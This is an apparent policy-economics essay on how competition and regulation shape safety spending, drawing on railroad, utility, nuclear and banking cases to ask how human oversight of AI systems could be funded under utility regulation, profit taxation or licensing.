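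In Ellig and McLaughlin's data, the accident rate fell from 2,292 per 100 million train-miles in 1978 to 358 in 2013. Using their model, they attribute about 89% of the fall to the Staggers Act. Before the Act, additional safety rules were associated with fewer accidents and additional economic rules with more. Afterwards, additional safety rules had no measurable effect. They conclude that economic regulation had weakened railroads' incentives to prevent accidents, that safety regulation had made up for this, and that the Act restored the incentives.

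The 89% figure is less certain than its precision suggests. Only three of the 36 years in the accident data come from before the Act took effect, and S would pick up any other lasting change that began around 1981. Accidents were also already falling, from more than 11,000 on the large railroads alone in 1978 to about 8,200 across the whole industry in 1980. Ellig and McLaughlin say that comparing the three years before and after the Act gives similar results. But the coefficients they print imply that the accident rate was 107 lower in 1981 and 183 higher in 1983 than before the Act. National rates fell in those years, so this may be a misprint. A word count also doesn't measure how strictly inspectors enforced the rules.

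The study's evidence on how the Act worked is also mixed. Switching fell as a share of train-miles at every railroad, as the argument predicts. Investment in track rose relative to assets, but this link appeared only in the model without the study's measures of regulation.

*Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates* (Dennis, 2002) separately supports the role of investment. Between 1983 and 1994, accidents caused by track fell as investment rose, but had no clear relation to federal inspections or compliance with track standards. As Ellig and McLaughlin acknowledge, safety rules may have prompted some of that investment. Savage (2004) compared workplace injuries on the railroads with those in similar manufacturing jobs from 1973 to 2001, which helps separate the railroads' record from general improvements in industrial safety. Railroad work became more dangerous before deregulation and much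 safer once the industry's finances recovered. Like Rose's results for small airlines, these studies suggest that relieving financial distress can prevent accidents, but they don't show how a railroad with plenty of money would behave.

### Cutting staff at profitable railroads

After two decades of mergers, seven large railroads remained in 2001. Ellig and McLaughlin found no consistent effect of mergers on accident rates. Profits kept growing as operating costs fell from just under 88% of revenue in 1990 to 73% in 2011 and 62% in 2021, according to GAO. Revenue exceeded operating costs by almost $18 billion in 2011 and by more than $28 billion in 2021.

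By then, six of the seven had adopted precision scheduled railroading, a strategy for moving freight with fewer trains, yards and people. GAO notes that it has no single definition. Over the decade to 2021, the seven railroads cut their combined staff by 28%, from nearly 159,000 to just under 115,000. They cut the staff who maintain locomotives and cars by almost 40%, train crews by 27% and track and structures staff by about 22%. Freight traffic fell by only 11%, so traffic per employee rose. Trains also became longer. At one railroad, the share of trains longer than 10,000 feet rose from under 3% in 2017 to over 25% in 2021.

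The railroads could have afforded to keep these people. At an assumed $130,000 each for pay and benefits, 44,000 employees would have cost $5.7 billion a year, about a fifth of the companies' operating profit in 2021. Regan (2023), a union leader, told Congress that the strategy's purpose was to raise profits by lowering operating costs as a share of revenue. Shareholders had pushed for the strategy. Activist investors helped put Hunter Harrison, who developed it, in charge of Canadian Pacific in 2012 and CSX in 2017. A railroad whose customers can't leave may still face pressure from owners who compare its costs with those of other railroads.

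BNSF, which the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway owns and which has no public shareholders of its own, did not adopt the strategy. Its staff fell by 9%, compared with 39% at CSX and Norfolk Southern. But ownership doesn't explain all the differences. Canadian National and Kansas City Southern, both listed companies that used the strategy, kept about as many people as before or slightly more. Canadian National had also started using it much earlier.

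FRA officials told GAO that the data were inconclusive about whether these changes had affected safety. Accident and injury rates rose and fell at each railroad, with no clear link to when it adopted the strategy, although some locations had short-term increases. Longer trains also complicate the comparison, because if a railroad carries the same freight in half as many trains and has the same number of accidents, its accident rate per train-mile doubles.

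Railroads generally said the changes had improved safety or made no difference. Union representatives and inspectors disagreed. They told GAO that conductors, rather than specialist mechanics, were checking cars before departure, and that railroads allowed too little time to do it well. They also described postponed maintenance, tired workers and shorter training. The FRA found 60% more violations of the limits on working hours in 2021 than in 2011, but employees had also become more likely to complain, so inspectors may have been catching a larger share of them. FRA officials warned that defects may take time to become bad enough to cause an accident, so data ending in 2021 could miss damage from recent cuts.

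### East Palestine and Hatfield

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Federal investigators concluded that a wheel bearing on a hopper car had overheated and failed, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*.

Transport Topics' *Rail Industry Defends Safety Record Amid Staffing Cuts* reports that unions had warned before the derailment that staff cuts could lead to disaster. But the National Transportation Safety Board did not name staffing in its probable cause statement. About 20 miles before East Palestine, a trackside detector had measured the bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, below Norfolk Southern's threshold for alerting the crew. The next detector's alarm came too late. The train had three people in the cab, so if staff cuts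 contributed, they more likely did so in the yards that checked the cars or at the remote desk that monitored the detectors. Even a visual check could have missed the fault, because the bearing sits inside a housing.

Three days later, officials let Norfolk Southern's contractors burn the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The fire chief in charge had 13 minutes to decide. The safety board later found that the burn was unnecessary, and that nobody had told him the chemical's manufacturer doubted the danger of an explosion. He had the authority needed for human oversight, but not enough information or time.

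A British accident shows how a company with a protected market can fail to keep track of the condition of its own equipment. In the 1990s the government split up and privatised the national railway. It gave the track to one company, Railtrack, which paid contractors to maintain it. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack and its contractor had known about the cracks for months, and a replacement rail already lay beside the line. Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed more than 1,200 speed restrictions across the country. A year later it went into administration, a form of insolvency. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002.

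In a 2007 study that Ellig and McLaughlin cite, Andrew Evans found no sign that privatisation had made accidents more common than the earlier trend would have predicted, although many people blamed it for the Hatfield crash. The crash exposed a serious failure of oversight, but such accidents are too rare for one to show a change in overall risk. Railtrack's monopoly did not prevent the failure, even though it meant that no competitor on its tracks could have forced it to neglect them.

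### Replacing crews and track inspectors

An American freight train usually carries an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is responsible for the train and its cargo. Railroads have long wanted to run some trains with only an engineer. They argue that an automatic system called positive train control can now stop a train before certain collisions and derailments.

In 2013, a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after its only crew member had parked it for the night. The FRA proposed requiring two-person crews in 2016, although Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. The railroad was small and financially weak, and it had only C$25 million in insurance. It soon went bankrupt, leaving others to bear most of the cost.

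The FRA abandoned the proposal in 2019, revived it in 2022 and adopted a rule in 2024 that requires two people on most trains. Railroads challenged the rule in court, arguing that the agency had reversed itself without good reason (Chiem, 2026, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*). In August 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the rule and found the safety case for it reasonable (Law360, *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*). The ruling does not settle how many accidents a second person prevents. As with cockpit crews, the unions that support the rule also have an interest in protecting jobs.

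Because the rule applies across the industry, a railroad can't undercut another by dropping its conductors. The rule doesn't cover trucks, so if driverless trucks become cheap and common, railroads will have to pay two people per train while competing with trucks that carry no one. Railroads could pass some of that cost on to captive shippers, but other customers could switch to trucks.

In a separate dispute, railroads want machines to replace some human track inspections. Federal rules require employees to inspect many main lines by eye twice a week. Automated equipment on a train measures the position and shape of the rails under the train's weight, and it can cover far more track than a person. In 2025 the railroads' trade association asked to cut visual inspections to two a month on lines that use this equipment. Late that year the FRA agreed to a smaller reduction. The decision fits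 the agency's wider policy. Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency was working to remove as many rules as it could without compromising safety and also planned to hire more inspectors.

Track workers object that the equipment finds only some of the defects people look for. It measures changes in the position of the rails well, but a person can also notice a blocked drain or loose fastenings before the rails move. Weather adds to the problem. KCUR's *Missouri could lose railroad jobs if Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern merge* (2026) reports that storms washed out track in southeast Nebraska in October 2026 and that maintenance crews worked overtime to prevent derailments. Using both methods would probably catch more defects than either alone, but railroads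 save on labour only if the equipment replaces some human inspections.

### The Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern merger

Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern want to merge in an $85 billion deal that would create the first railroad to span the United States and reduce the number of major railroads from six to five. Workers, shippers and rival railroads oppose the deal (Baratta, 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*). The decision belongs to the Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1996. Since 2001, the board's rules have required mergers between major railroads to enhance competition. Five state attorneys general who oppose the deal say the board has never applied this test (Knudsen, Kobach and colleagues, 2026, *Union Pacific's Proposal to Buy Norfolk Southern*).

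The board rejected the first application, from December 2025, as incomplete. The companies applied again in April 2026, and in August the board set a schedule for the review. Union Pacific (2026) announced in September that the board had since refused to dismiss the application without a full review. The review was still under way in late November.

The merger could make railroads safer or more dangerous. Trains could cross the country without changing railroads, which would reduce dangerous switching. But Nate Lee, a track worker and union official at BNSF, told KCUR that a merged company might employ fewer people to repair its lines, and that exhausted workers miss things. Union Pacific has promised union employees jobs for life. The union that negotiated the promise supports the merger, but the track workers' union does not trust the promise.

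In March 2026 Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, told shippers at a meeting that he would probably raise rates by 3% or 4% for those who had opposed the merger, "just to teach you a lesson". The company fought to keep a video of the remark private until a judge ordered its release in October. Vena has since apologised and said he was joking, according to RTTNews' *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Say Looking Forward To STB's Continued Evaluation* (2026). Canadian Pacific Kansas City, a competing railroad, argued that the remark had discouraged shippers from taking part in the board's review of the merger, and asked the board to end the review. Union Pacific says it does not retaliate against customers.

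Even as a joke, the remark shows how market power could weaken outside checks on a railroad. Regulators rely partly on shippers to report poor service and unfair rates. A captive shipper, one that can't move its freight by truck, is less free to complain because the railroad could raise its rates the next year.

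## Regulated utility monopolies as a way to pay for oversight

Most households cannot choose which company owns the wires and pipes that reach them, so a regulator sets the company's prices based on its costs. If those costs include the wages of people who check the equipment, every customer pays a share, and no cheaper rival can take the customers away. A regulated utility should therefore find it easier to afford human oversight than an airline or a trucking company does. Whether it also has a reason to pay for it depends on how the regulator treats wages, machines and savings.

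### How regulators set a utility's prices

The government gives a utility the exclusive right to serve a territory, and in return the utility must serve everyone there at controlled prices. Private companies deliver about 70% of America's electricity and 95% of its natural gas under this arrangement, according to *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), a proposal from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. The usual justification is that a second network of wires or pipes would double a very large cost without improving the service.

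American regulators mostly use rate-of-return regulation, in which prices cover a company's allowed costs plus a set return on its invested capital. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, from the association of state utility commissions, gives the basic formula:

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the value of the equipment the utility has paid for but not yet written off. Depreciation recovers the cost of that equipment over its life, and the allowed return pays interest to lenders and a profit to shareholders. NARUC describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)", because a utility that spends more than the regulator expected will earn less.

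*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) describes how a price review works. The utility submits its planned spending, typically for the next three to five years. The commission chooses a test year, 12 months whose costs represent the whole period, and decides which of those costs are prudent, meaning that a careful manager would have incurred them given what was known at the time. Shareholders pay for anything the commission rejects. Wages and fuel are fairly easy to judge, but the return that shareholders need is much harder because nobody can observe it directly.

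Between reviews, most prices stay fixed and a utility keeps what it saves. This rewards managers for finding cheaper ways to do a job, but also for leaving it undone. Utilities can influence the time between reviews because they usually decide when to ask for new prices. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that this time grew longer when the existing return favoured the company and shorter when it did not.

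### Overseers and machines in the same formula

Suppose a regulated AI utility must monitor systems that millions of people use. It can employ overseers for $200 million a year, or it can buy an automated monitoring system for $1 billion and write it off over ten years. The regulator allows a return of 9%, and there are no taxes.

The cost of the overseers is an operating expense, so it adds $200 million a year to customers' bills but nothing to the utility's profit. The system adds $190 million to bills in its first year, made up of $100 million of depreciation and a $90 million return to investors. The return then shrinks as the utility writes the system off.

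| Choice | Customers pay in year 1 | Customers pay over ten years | Investors' return over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers at $200m a year | $200m | $2,000m | $0 |
| System costing $1bn | $190m | $1,495m | $495m |
| System costing $1.5bn | $285m | $2,243m | $743m |

If the system costs $1 billion, it is cheaper for customers too, and a regulator should welcome it if it works as well as human overseers do. If it costs $1.5 billion, customers would be better off with the overseers, but investors would still earn a return only on the system.

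Much of that return compensates investors for what their money could have earned elsewhere. If they could earn 7% on an equally risky investment, they gain two percentage points, or $20 million in the first year of the $1 billion system and $110 million over its life. Investors gain nothing from the overseers, however well the overseers work.

The gap between reviews gives the utility a further reason to employ fewer overseers. If it dismisses half of them the day after a review, it keeps $100 million a year until the next one. Over three years, that is $300 million, far more than the $110 million it gains from owning the system for a decade. At the next review, the commission would lower prices to match the smaller wage bill, and the utility would have to ask for more money to hire the overseers back.

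A prudence review is poorly suited to catching a utility that spends too little by employing too few overseers, because the review is meant to find overspending.

### The Averch–Johnson bias towards capital

Averch and Johnson (1962) worked out the general form of this problem in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*. They modelled a monopoly whose regulator limits its rate of return, and applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry. They concluded that such a firm does not produce its output at the lowest possible cost.

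Let R be the firm's revenue, L its labour, w the wage, K its capital and r the cost of that capital. The regulator limits the firm's earnings after wages to a share s of its capital, so that R − wL ≤ sK. When the firm reaches this limit, its profit is

R − wL − rK = (s − r)K.

If s is greater than r, each additional dollar of capital raises the profit that the regulator permits. The firm therefore uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require. It behaves as if a dollar of capital cost it only

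r − (s − r)λ/(1 − λ),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. An AI utility in this position would buy some monitoring systems that cost more than the overseers they replace.

The bias toward machines depends on an allowed return (s) above the cost of capital (r). If s equals r, the firm makes no profit on additional capital and is indifferent between machines and people. If s is below r, it loses money on every new machine and will try to avoid buying any. The American Economic Liberties Project proposes setting s equal to r, which would remove the reward for choosing machines.

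A commission would have to hit that target exactly. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that narrowing the gap between s and r without closing it makes the distortion worse. The utility wants as much capital as the limit allows whether its margin is two points or half a point, and a lower s lets it add more capital before its earnings per dollar of capital fall below s. Even if s equals r, the utility has no reason to choose the cheaper option or keep costs down. Commissions tend to set s too high rather than too low, because a company that earns less than its cost of capital cannot raise money.

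According to the notes, Averch and Johnson's result is often overstated. It compares the regulated firm with the cheapest way of producing the same output. An unregulated monopolist would produce a different amount and might use even more capital per worker. The model therefore does not imply that an AI utility would employ fewer overseers than an AI monopoly without price control. In practice, audits of large purchases and long gaps between reviews also weaken the bias toward capital.

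Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested the theory with four decades of price reviews at American electricity and gas companies. They found that over the past three decades, regulators had allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points above the estimated cost of equity. In the 2025 version of the paper, a one-point increase in the allowed return on equity was associated with 3% to 4% more capital. *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) lowers the estimate to 2% to 4%. Both versions put the excess cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year. Most of this comes from excessive returns on capital in general, and the cost of overbuilding is modest.

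Earlier evidence for the bias was weak, and the new estimates do not show that machines replaced people. They show no clear change in operating costs, and the data do not separate overseers from other employees. The threat to human overseers is therefore still a prediction from theory. It could be greater for AI than for electricity, because monitoring software can take over an overseer's task, while a new power line seldom replaces a line inspector.

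### Making a utility spend the money on overseers

A commission can ring-fence the $200 million oversight budget by putting it in a separate account and requiring the utility to return whatever it does not spend. The utility then cannot profit from dismissing overseers. But it also loses its reason to look for savings, and it can still spend the whole budget on reviewers who approve everything.

A second remedy treats wages and machines the same. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, adds a fixed share of a network company's total spending to its asset base, whatever the money bought. If the share were half, $200 million of wages would add $100 million to the asset base each year, and the company would earn a return on that amount just as it does on machines. This corrects the bias towards capital, but an allowed return above the cost of capital would then reward hiring unnecessary staff as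 well. The company could still gain by spending less than planned between reviews, because Ofgem lets companies keep part of any saving.

A staffing requirement is more direct. The regulator sets how many people must be on duty and what qualifications they need, and a utility that doesn't meet the requirement breaks the law even if it hasn't cut its budget. American nuclear plants, for example, must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. As with train crews, someone has to revise the number as machines improve.

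All three remedies can ensure that overseers are present, but not that they stay alert. At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a regulated monopoly employed the required operators and recovered their wages from its customers. In March 1987 the federal safety regulator learned that some of them had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, and it stayed closed for about two years.

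### Who watches a nuclear plant

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities ran almost every American nuclear reactor, including the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that partly melted in March 1979. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. An indicator light led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency water supply. The utility had paid for operators with the authority to intervene, but they did not have the right information.

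Outsiders now check nuclear plants in two main ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and moves them to another site after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff. Other inspectors visit to examine particular subjects, such as security. They read records, watch drills and maintenance work, and test equipment. The NRC publishes its findings, and it can fine a company or close its plant.

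Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and in recent years the annual fee has been about $5 million per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour earns about $470 million a year, so the fee is roughly 1% of its revenue. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and a company can't choose its inspectors or withhold their pay. At Boeing, by contrast, the employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration depended on the company for their careers.

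The second check comes from the industry. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people from other plants to evaluate each site and spread good practice. The companies knew that an accident at one plant could lead to the closure of all plants, so each had a motive to check the others. INPO can't close a plant, but its ratings go to the chief executives and affect what a plant pays for insurance. Its criticism of Peach Bottom's owner helped force out the company's top management in 1988. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which may encourage plant staff to speak openly, but it means the public can't judge either the plants or the evaluators.

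These checks have failed too. In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had wanted reactors of this type to check for such leaks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed this largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the plant's inspections, and paid $28 million.

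### Nuclear safety after the plants lost their guaranteed prices

When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. The rest stayed under price regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups, so comparing them comes close to testing whether income protected from competition makes nuclear plants safer.

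The plants that faced competition produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. Their 2011 working paper valued the additional electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

Critics feared that the new owners had achieved this by neglecting safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that safety had improved. She compared changes in safety at reactors that switched to market prices with changes over the same years at reactors that did not, which removes the effect of industry-wide improvements. The two groups had similar safety records before the sales.

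An earlier version, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, reports that after a sale, unplanned shutdowns and other sudden power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by the NRC by 35%. Workers' total exposure to radiation fell by 25%. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The average reactor had fewer than one unplanned power change a year. The reactors were also running more, which created more opportunities for accidents. Per unit of electricity generated, power changes fell by a statistically significant 28% and enforcement actions by a statistically significant 42%.

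Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event often stops a reactor from producing. At the prices assumed above, each idle day costs the owner $1.44 million in sales. A utility under rate-of-return regulation could buy replacement power from a gas plant and pass the cost on to its customers. Its commission could refuse to allow this, but outages are partly a matter of chance, so a manager could blame bad luck. Guaranteed income provided money for prevention, but it also protected the utility from the cost of its own failures.

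Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their replication weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but it does not support the fear that competition made them more dangerous.

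The result depends on the NRC. Hausman stresses that a plant loses money after a safety problem partly because a strong regulator can keep it closed. In a 2014 summary of her research, she adds that an owner about to close a plant for good may skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. The data also cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Market prices give an owner less reason to care about things that have little effect on how much electricity a plant sells, such as security guards and the storage of used fuel. Federal law also caps what a company must pay after a disaster.

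The nuclear result relies on a link between safety and output that AI systems usually lack. A reactor that has a fire stops earning, but an AI system that wrongly refuses a claim or gives dangerous advice usually keeps running and earning unless a regulator has the power to switch it off.

### How PG&E spent less on gas safety than its customers had paid for

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is the main gas and electricity utility in northern California. On 9 September 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators traced the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956, which PG&E's records wrongly listed as seamless. Control-room staff had trouble working out what had happened, and it took 95 minutes to stop the gas because employees had to travel to the valves and close them by hand.

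PG&E could have spent its whole safety budget and still earned more than its allowed return. Auditors working for the California Public Utilities Commission found that between the late 1990s and 2010, the company spent about $39 million less on operating and maintaining its gas transmission system, and about $93 million less on capital projects, than the amounts built into its prices. Over much the same period, its gas transmission and storage business collected about $430 million more than it needed to earn its allowed return.

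Nobody can say exactly what the unspent budget paid for, because money is interchangeable within a company, or show that spending it would have led PG&E to find the bad weld. But the case fits the incentive in the worked example, because the regulator had set prices on the assumption that PG&E would do certain work, and the company kept the savings when it did less.

The failure to spend on capital projects fits poorly with Averch and Johnson's model, in which a utility should have been eager to replace old pipes. But a new pipe brings in no additional revenue until the regulator adds it to the rate base at the next review, so postponing it saves money immediately. The bias towards capital and the reward for underspending can conflict, and at PG&E the reward for underspending seems to have been stronger.

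After the explosion, the commission made PG&E account separately for some pipeline safety work and return unspent money to customers. In 2015 it imposed a $1.6 billion penalty. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation, but the maximum criminal fine was only $3 million. Federal investigators also blamed the commission for failing to notice the weaknesses in PG&E's inspections, and emails released in 2014 showed PG&E executives privately lobbying commission officials over which judge would hear one of the company's price reviews.

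### FirstEnergy's bribes in Ohio

FirstEnergy went further and bribed the people who were supposed to control it. By 2018 its two Ohio nuclear plants, including Davis-Besse, were losing money in competition with cheap natural gas, and the subsidiary that owned them had gone bankrupt. In 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which would have made the state's electricity customers pay the plants more than $1 billion. The law also protected the revenue of FirstEnergy's regulated utilities if customers used less power.

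FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, in return for his help with the law. The company agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy.

FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Samuel Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, so that he would use the office to further its interests. The company wanted to avoid a full price review due in 2024, and in November 2019 the commission dropped the requirement. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before his trial.

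The case is partly about a firm that tried to escape competition, which had put the nuclear plants in trouble. But it also shows why price control invites attempts to buy influence. A utility's price depends on a few commissioners and legislators rather than on thousands of buyers and sellers, and $60 million is a small investment if it can bring in $1 billion. A federal audit later found that FirstEnergy had recorded some of its lobbying costs in accounts that fed into customers' prices, so captive customers may have helped to pay for the campaign against their own interests.

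An AI utility would have even more to gain, because its regulator would control the prices and oversight budget of a technology on which many other companies and public bodies might depend. The utility would also know far more about that technology than the regulator. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis point to research showing that state commissions already lack the money and expertise to challenge electricity companies. They also found that commissions tended to approve returns in whole numbers, which suggests that the commissions relied more on rules of thumb than on calculation.

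### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI services may tend towards monopoly. Building one takes a large investment in data and computing, while serving another customer costs little, and each customer supplies data that can improve the service. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI industry into layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find too little competition in several of them.

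The remedies they draw from utility law mainly concern access and ownership. A company that controls one layer might have to serve all customers on equal terms or stay out of the layers above it. The government could also offer its own computing power. Such rules would reduce concentration risk, because a dominant cloud company could no longer favour its own models or cut off a rival. But they would not pay for human oversight, because a company could serve everyone equally and still employ nobody to check what its systems did. Funding oversight through utility regulation would also require someone to set the company's prices.

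State commissions are poorly placed to regulate AI companies as utilities. They oversee wires and pipes within their states, whereas a model in one data centre can serve customers in every state and most countries. A national commission would avoid 50 conflicting sets of prices, but it would need new powers from Congress. A hospital in Germany that used the model would also depend on prices and staffing levels set by officials in Washington who do not answer to German voters.

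Any regulator would need information that AI companies now mostly keep private, including what they spend on chips, electricity and staff, and how long each asset will stay useful. A model that costs $3 billion to train adds $3 billion to a single year's costs if it lasts one year and $1 billion a year if it lasts three. The same model may power a chatbot, a programming tool and a service for other businesses, so the regulator must decide how much of the training cost each group of customers should bear. If a developer buys computing from a cloud company that owns part of the developer, the regulator must also check that the price is genuine. The regulator could learn little about oversight from the wage bill alone, so it would also need to know the number of overseers, the cases they handle, the time they have and how many planted errors they catch.

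Costs would also change too quickly for the usual reviews. Gundlach and colleagues found that AI prices fell by a factor of five a year at the low end of their range. If a utility's costs fell that fast, a price that matched its costs today would be 25 times too high in two years. At Zhu's slower estimate of about 40% a year, it would be almost three times too high. The regulator could review prices every few months or use a formula that lowered them automatically, but if the formula assumed too fast a decline, the utility would be under pressure to cut its oversight budget first.

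Exclusive rights would also be difficult to grant. An electricity company has an exclusive territory because rivals would have to build a second set of wires. Several companies already sell advanced AI models, and customers can use foreign models over the internet. A government would have to exclude all but one of these companies or regulate the prices of several at once. If it let unsupervised rivals sell, they could undercut the utility, as in Arrow's model of a drastic cost advantage, and no pricing formula would guarantee the utility's revenue.

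Two other features of utility regulation could work against safety. The first is its bias towards capital. If an AI utility owned $50 billion of data centres and its allowed return exceeded its cost of capital by two percentage points, its investors would gain $1 billion a year, and more if it built more. Regulation meant to fund caution would then reward building the capacity to train larger models. The second is the duty to serve. An electricity company can't normally refuse a customer because it dislikes what the customer does with the power, but an AI developer may need to cut off someone who is using its model to plan an attack. The law would have to allow such refusals without letting the utility use them to punish critics or competitors.

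Unlike other forms of protection from competition, price control can cover the cost of overseers without also giving the owners large excess profits. A government can also impose oversight duties through a licence without controlling prices, as it partly does with banks.

### Taxing AI profits instead of controlling prices

A government could instead let a few AI companies earn large profits and tax them. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (Nayebi, 2026) models how capable AI would have to become before the tax revenue could pay for a large public transfer. Its benchmark is a payment of $12,000 a year to each American adult, about 11% of GDP. The same money could pay for public services or, presumably, for inspectors.

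In his model, revenue as a share of GDP is

Θ(1 − c)(R + θ/ε).

R is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of automated capital, and it rises as AI becomes more capable. The government captures a fraction Θ of this income after a fraction c is spent on operating and compliance costs. θ is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 1/4 for four equal firms. ε is the elasticity of demand. The term θ/ε is the extra profit from weak competition, and it is zero under perfect competition.

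Suppose the government captures a third of the income and costs take 60%. With perfect competition, R must reach about 83% of GDP to fund the transfer. With four equal firms and an elasticity of 2, θ/ε is 12.5%, and R must reach only about 71%. Concentration makes the transfer easier to fund, but most of this effect disappears as a market moves from a single firm to a handful.

Nayebi's headline figures are less reliable than the direction of his result. He estimates that at today's effective American tax rate of 14.5%, AI would have to become about 5.6 times as productive at automatable tasks to fund a transfer of 11% of GDP. But a 14.5% tax on the 40% of capital income left after costs raises only 5.8% of capital income. Even if the owners of capital received all of GDP, the government would collect 5.8% of it, so in a competitive market no level of AI capability could fund the transfer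 at that tax rate. The model also applies the profit margin of AI companies to the whole economy, which exaggerates the effect of concentration.

Nayebi does not recommend monopoly. He warns that the concentration that increases profits can also shut out new companies, make it expensive for customers to switch, and leave governments and users dependent on a few suppliers. His model leaves out these harms, so it cannot show whether the extra revenue outweighs them. He suggests that governments pair competition policy with better ways to claim a share of AI income, such as royalties, public ownership stakes and disclosure rules for large AI vendors. The disclosures would cover contracts, subcontractors and the location of computing, and would also give a price regulator some of the information it lacks.

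Taxing profits and controlling prices draw on the same money. If a commission holds prices down to cost plus a fair return, customers keep the monopoly rent and the treasury has little left to tax. If the government leaves the rent with the companies and taxes it, they have more to spend on overseers but no duty to hire any. The government also acquires an interest in their profits, because whenever a regulator made a company switch off a dangerous system, the treasury would lose revenue that the government had already promised to voters.

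## Bank charters and proposals to license AI developers

A bank needs a charter, a government licence to take deposits. If the government issues few charters, each one brings its owner extra profit for years, and the owner loses that profit if the bank fails and the regulator withdraws the charter. Limiting the number of licences can therefore give firms a financial reason to be careful, without a regulator setting their prices as one does for utilities.

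### What a charter is worth

A charter is worth the sum of the rents its owner expects from it, with later rents counting for less. If a bank earns a rent of 8 a year and its owner discounts the future at 10% a year, its charter is worth 80.

Suppose the bank can make a one-off gain of 10 from a risky strategy that carries a 20% chance of losing its charter, which is worth 80. The expected loss is 16, so the owner declines. If new banks then enter and push the rent down to 3 a year, the charter is worth only 30. The expected loss falls to 6, which is less than the gain, so the owner adopts the strategy.

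More generally, let G be the gain, p the chance that the strategy fails, V the value of the charter, and q the chance that the regulator withdraws the charter after a failure. The owner stays careful if

pqV > G.

With G at 10, p at 20% and a regulator that always acts (q = 1), the charter must be worth more than 50.

Deposit insurance makes this incentive especially important for banks. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, and if the insurer also charges every bank the same premium, a risky bank pays nothing extra. Shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while the insurer bears much of the loss, so the charter is one of the few things shareholders stand to lose. An AI developer is in a similar position if its systems could harm people it would never have to compensate.

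### What happened when American banks faced more competition

US deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, although it rewarded risk from the start. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s. He argued that competition had reduced the value of bank charters, so banks took more risk and held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

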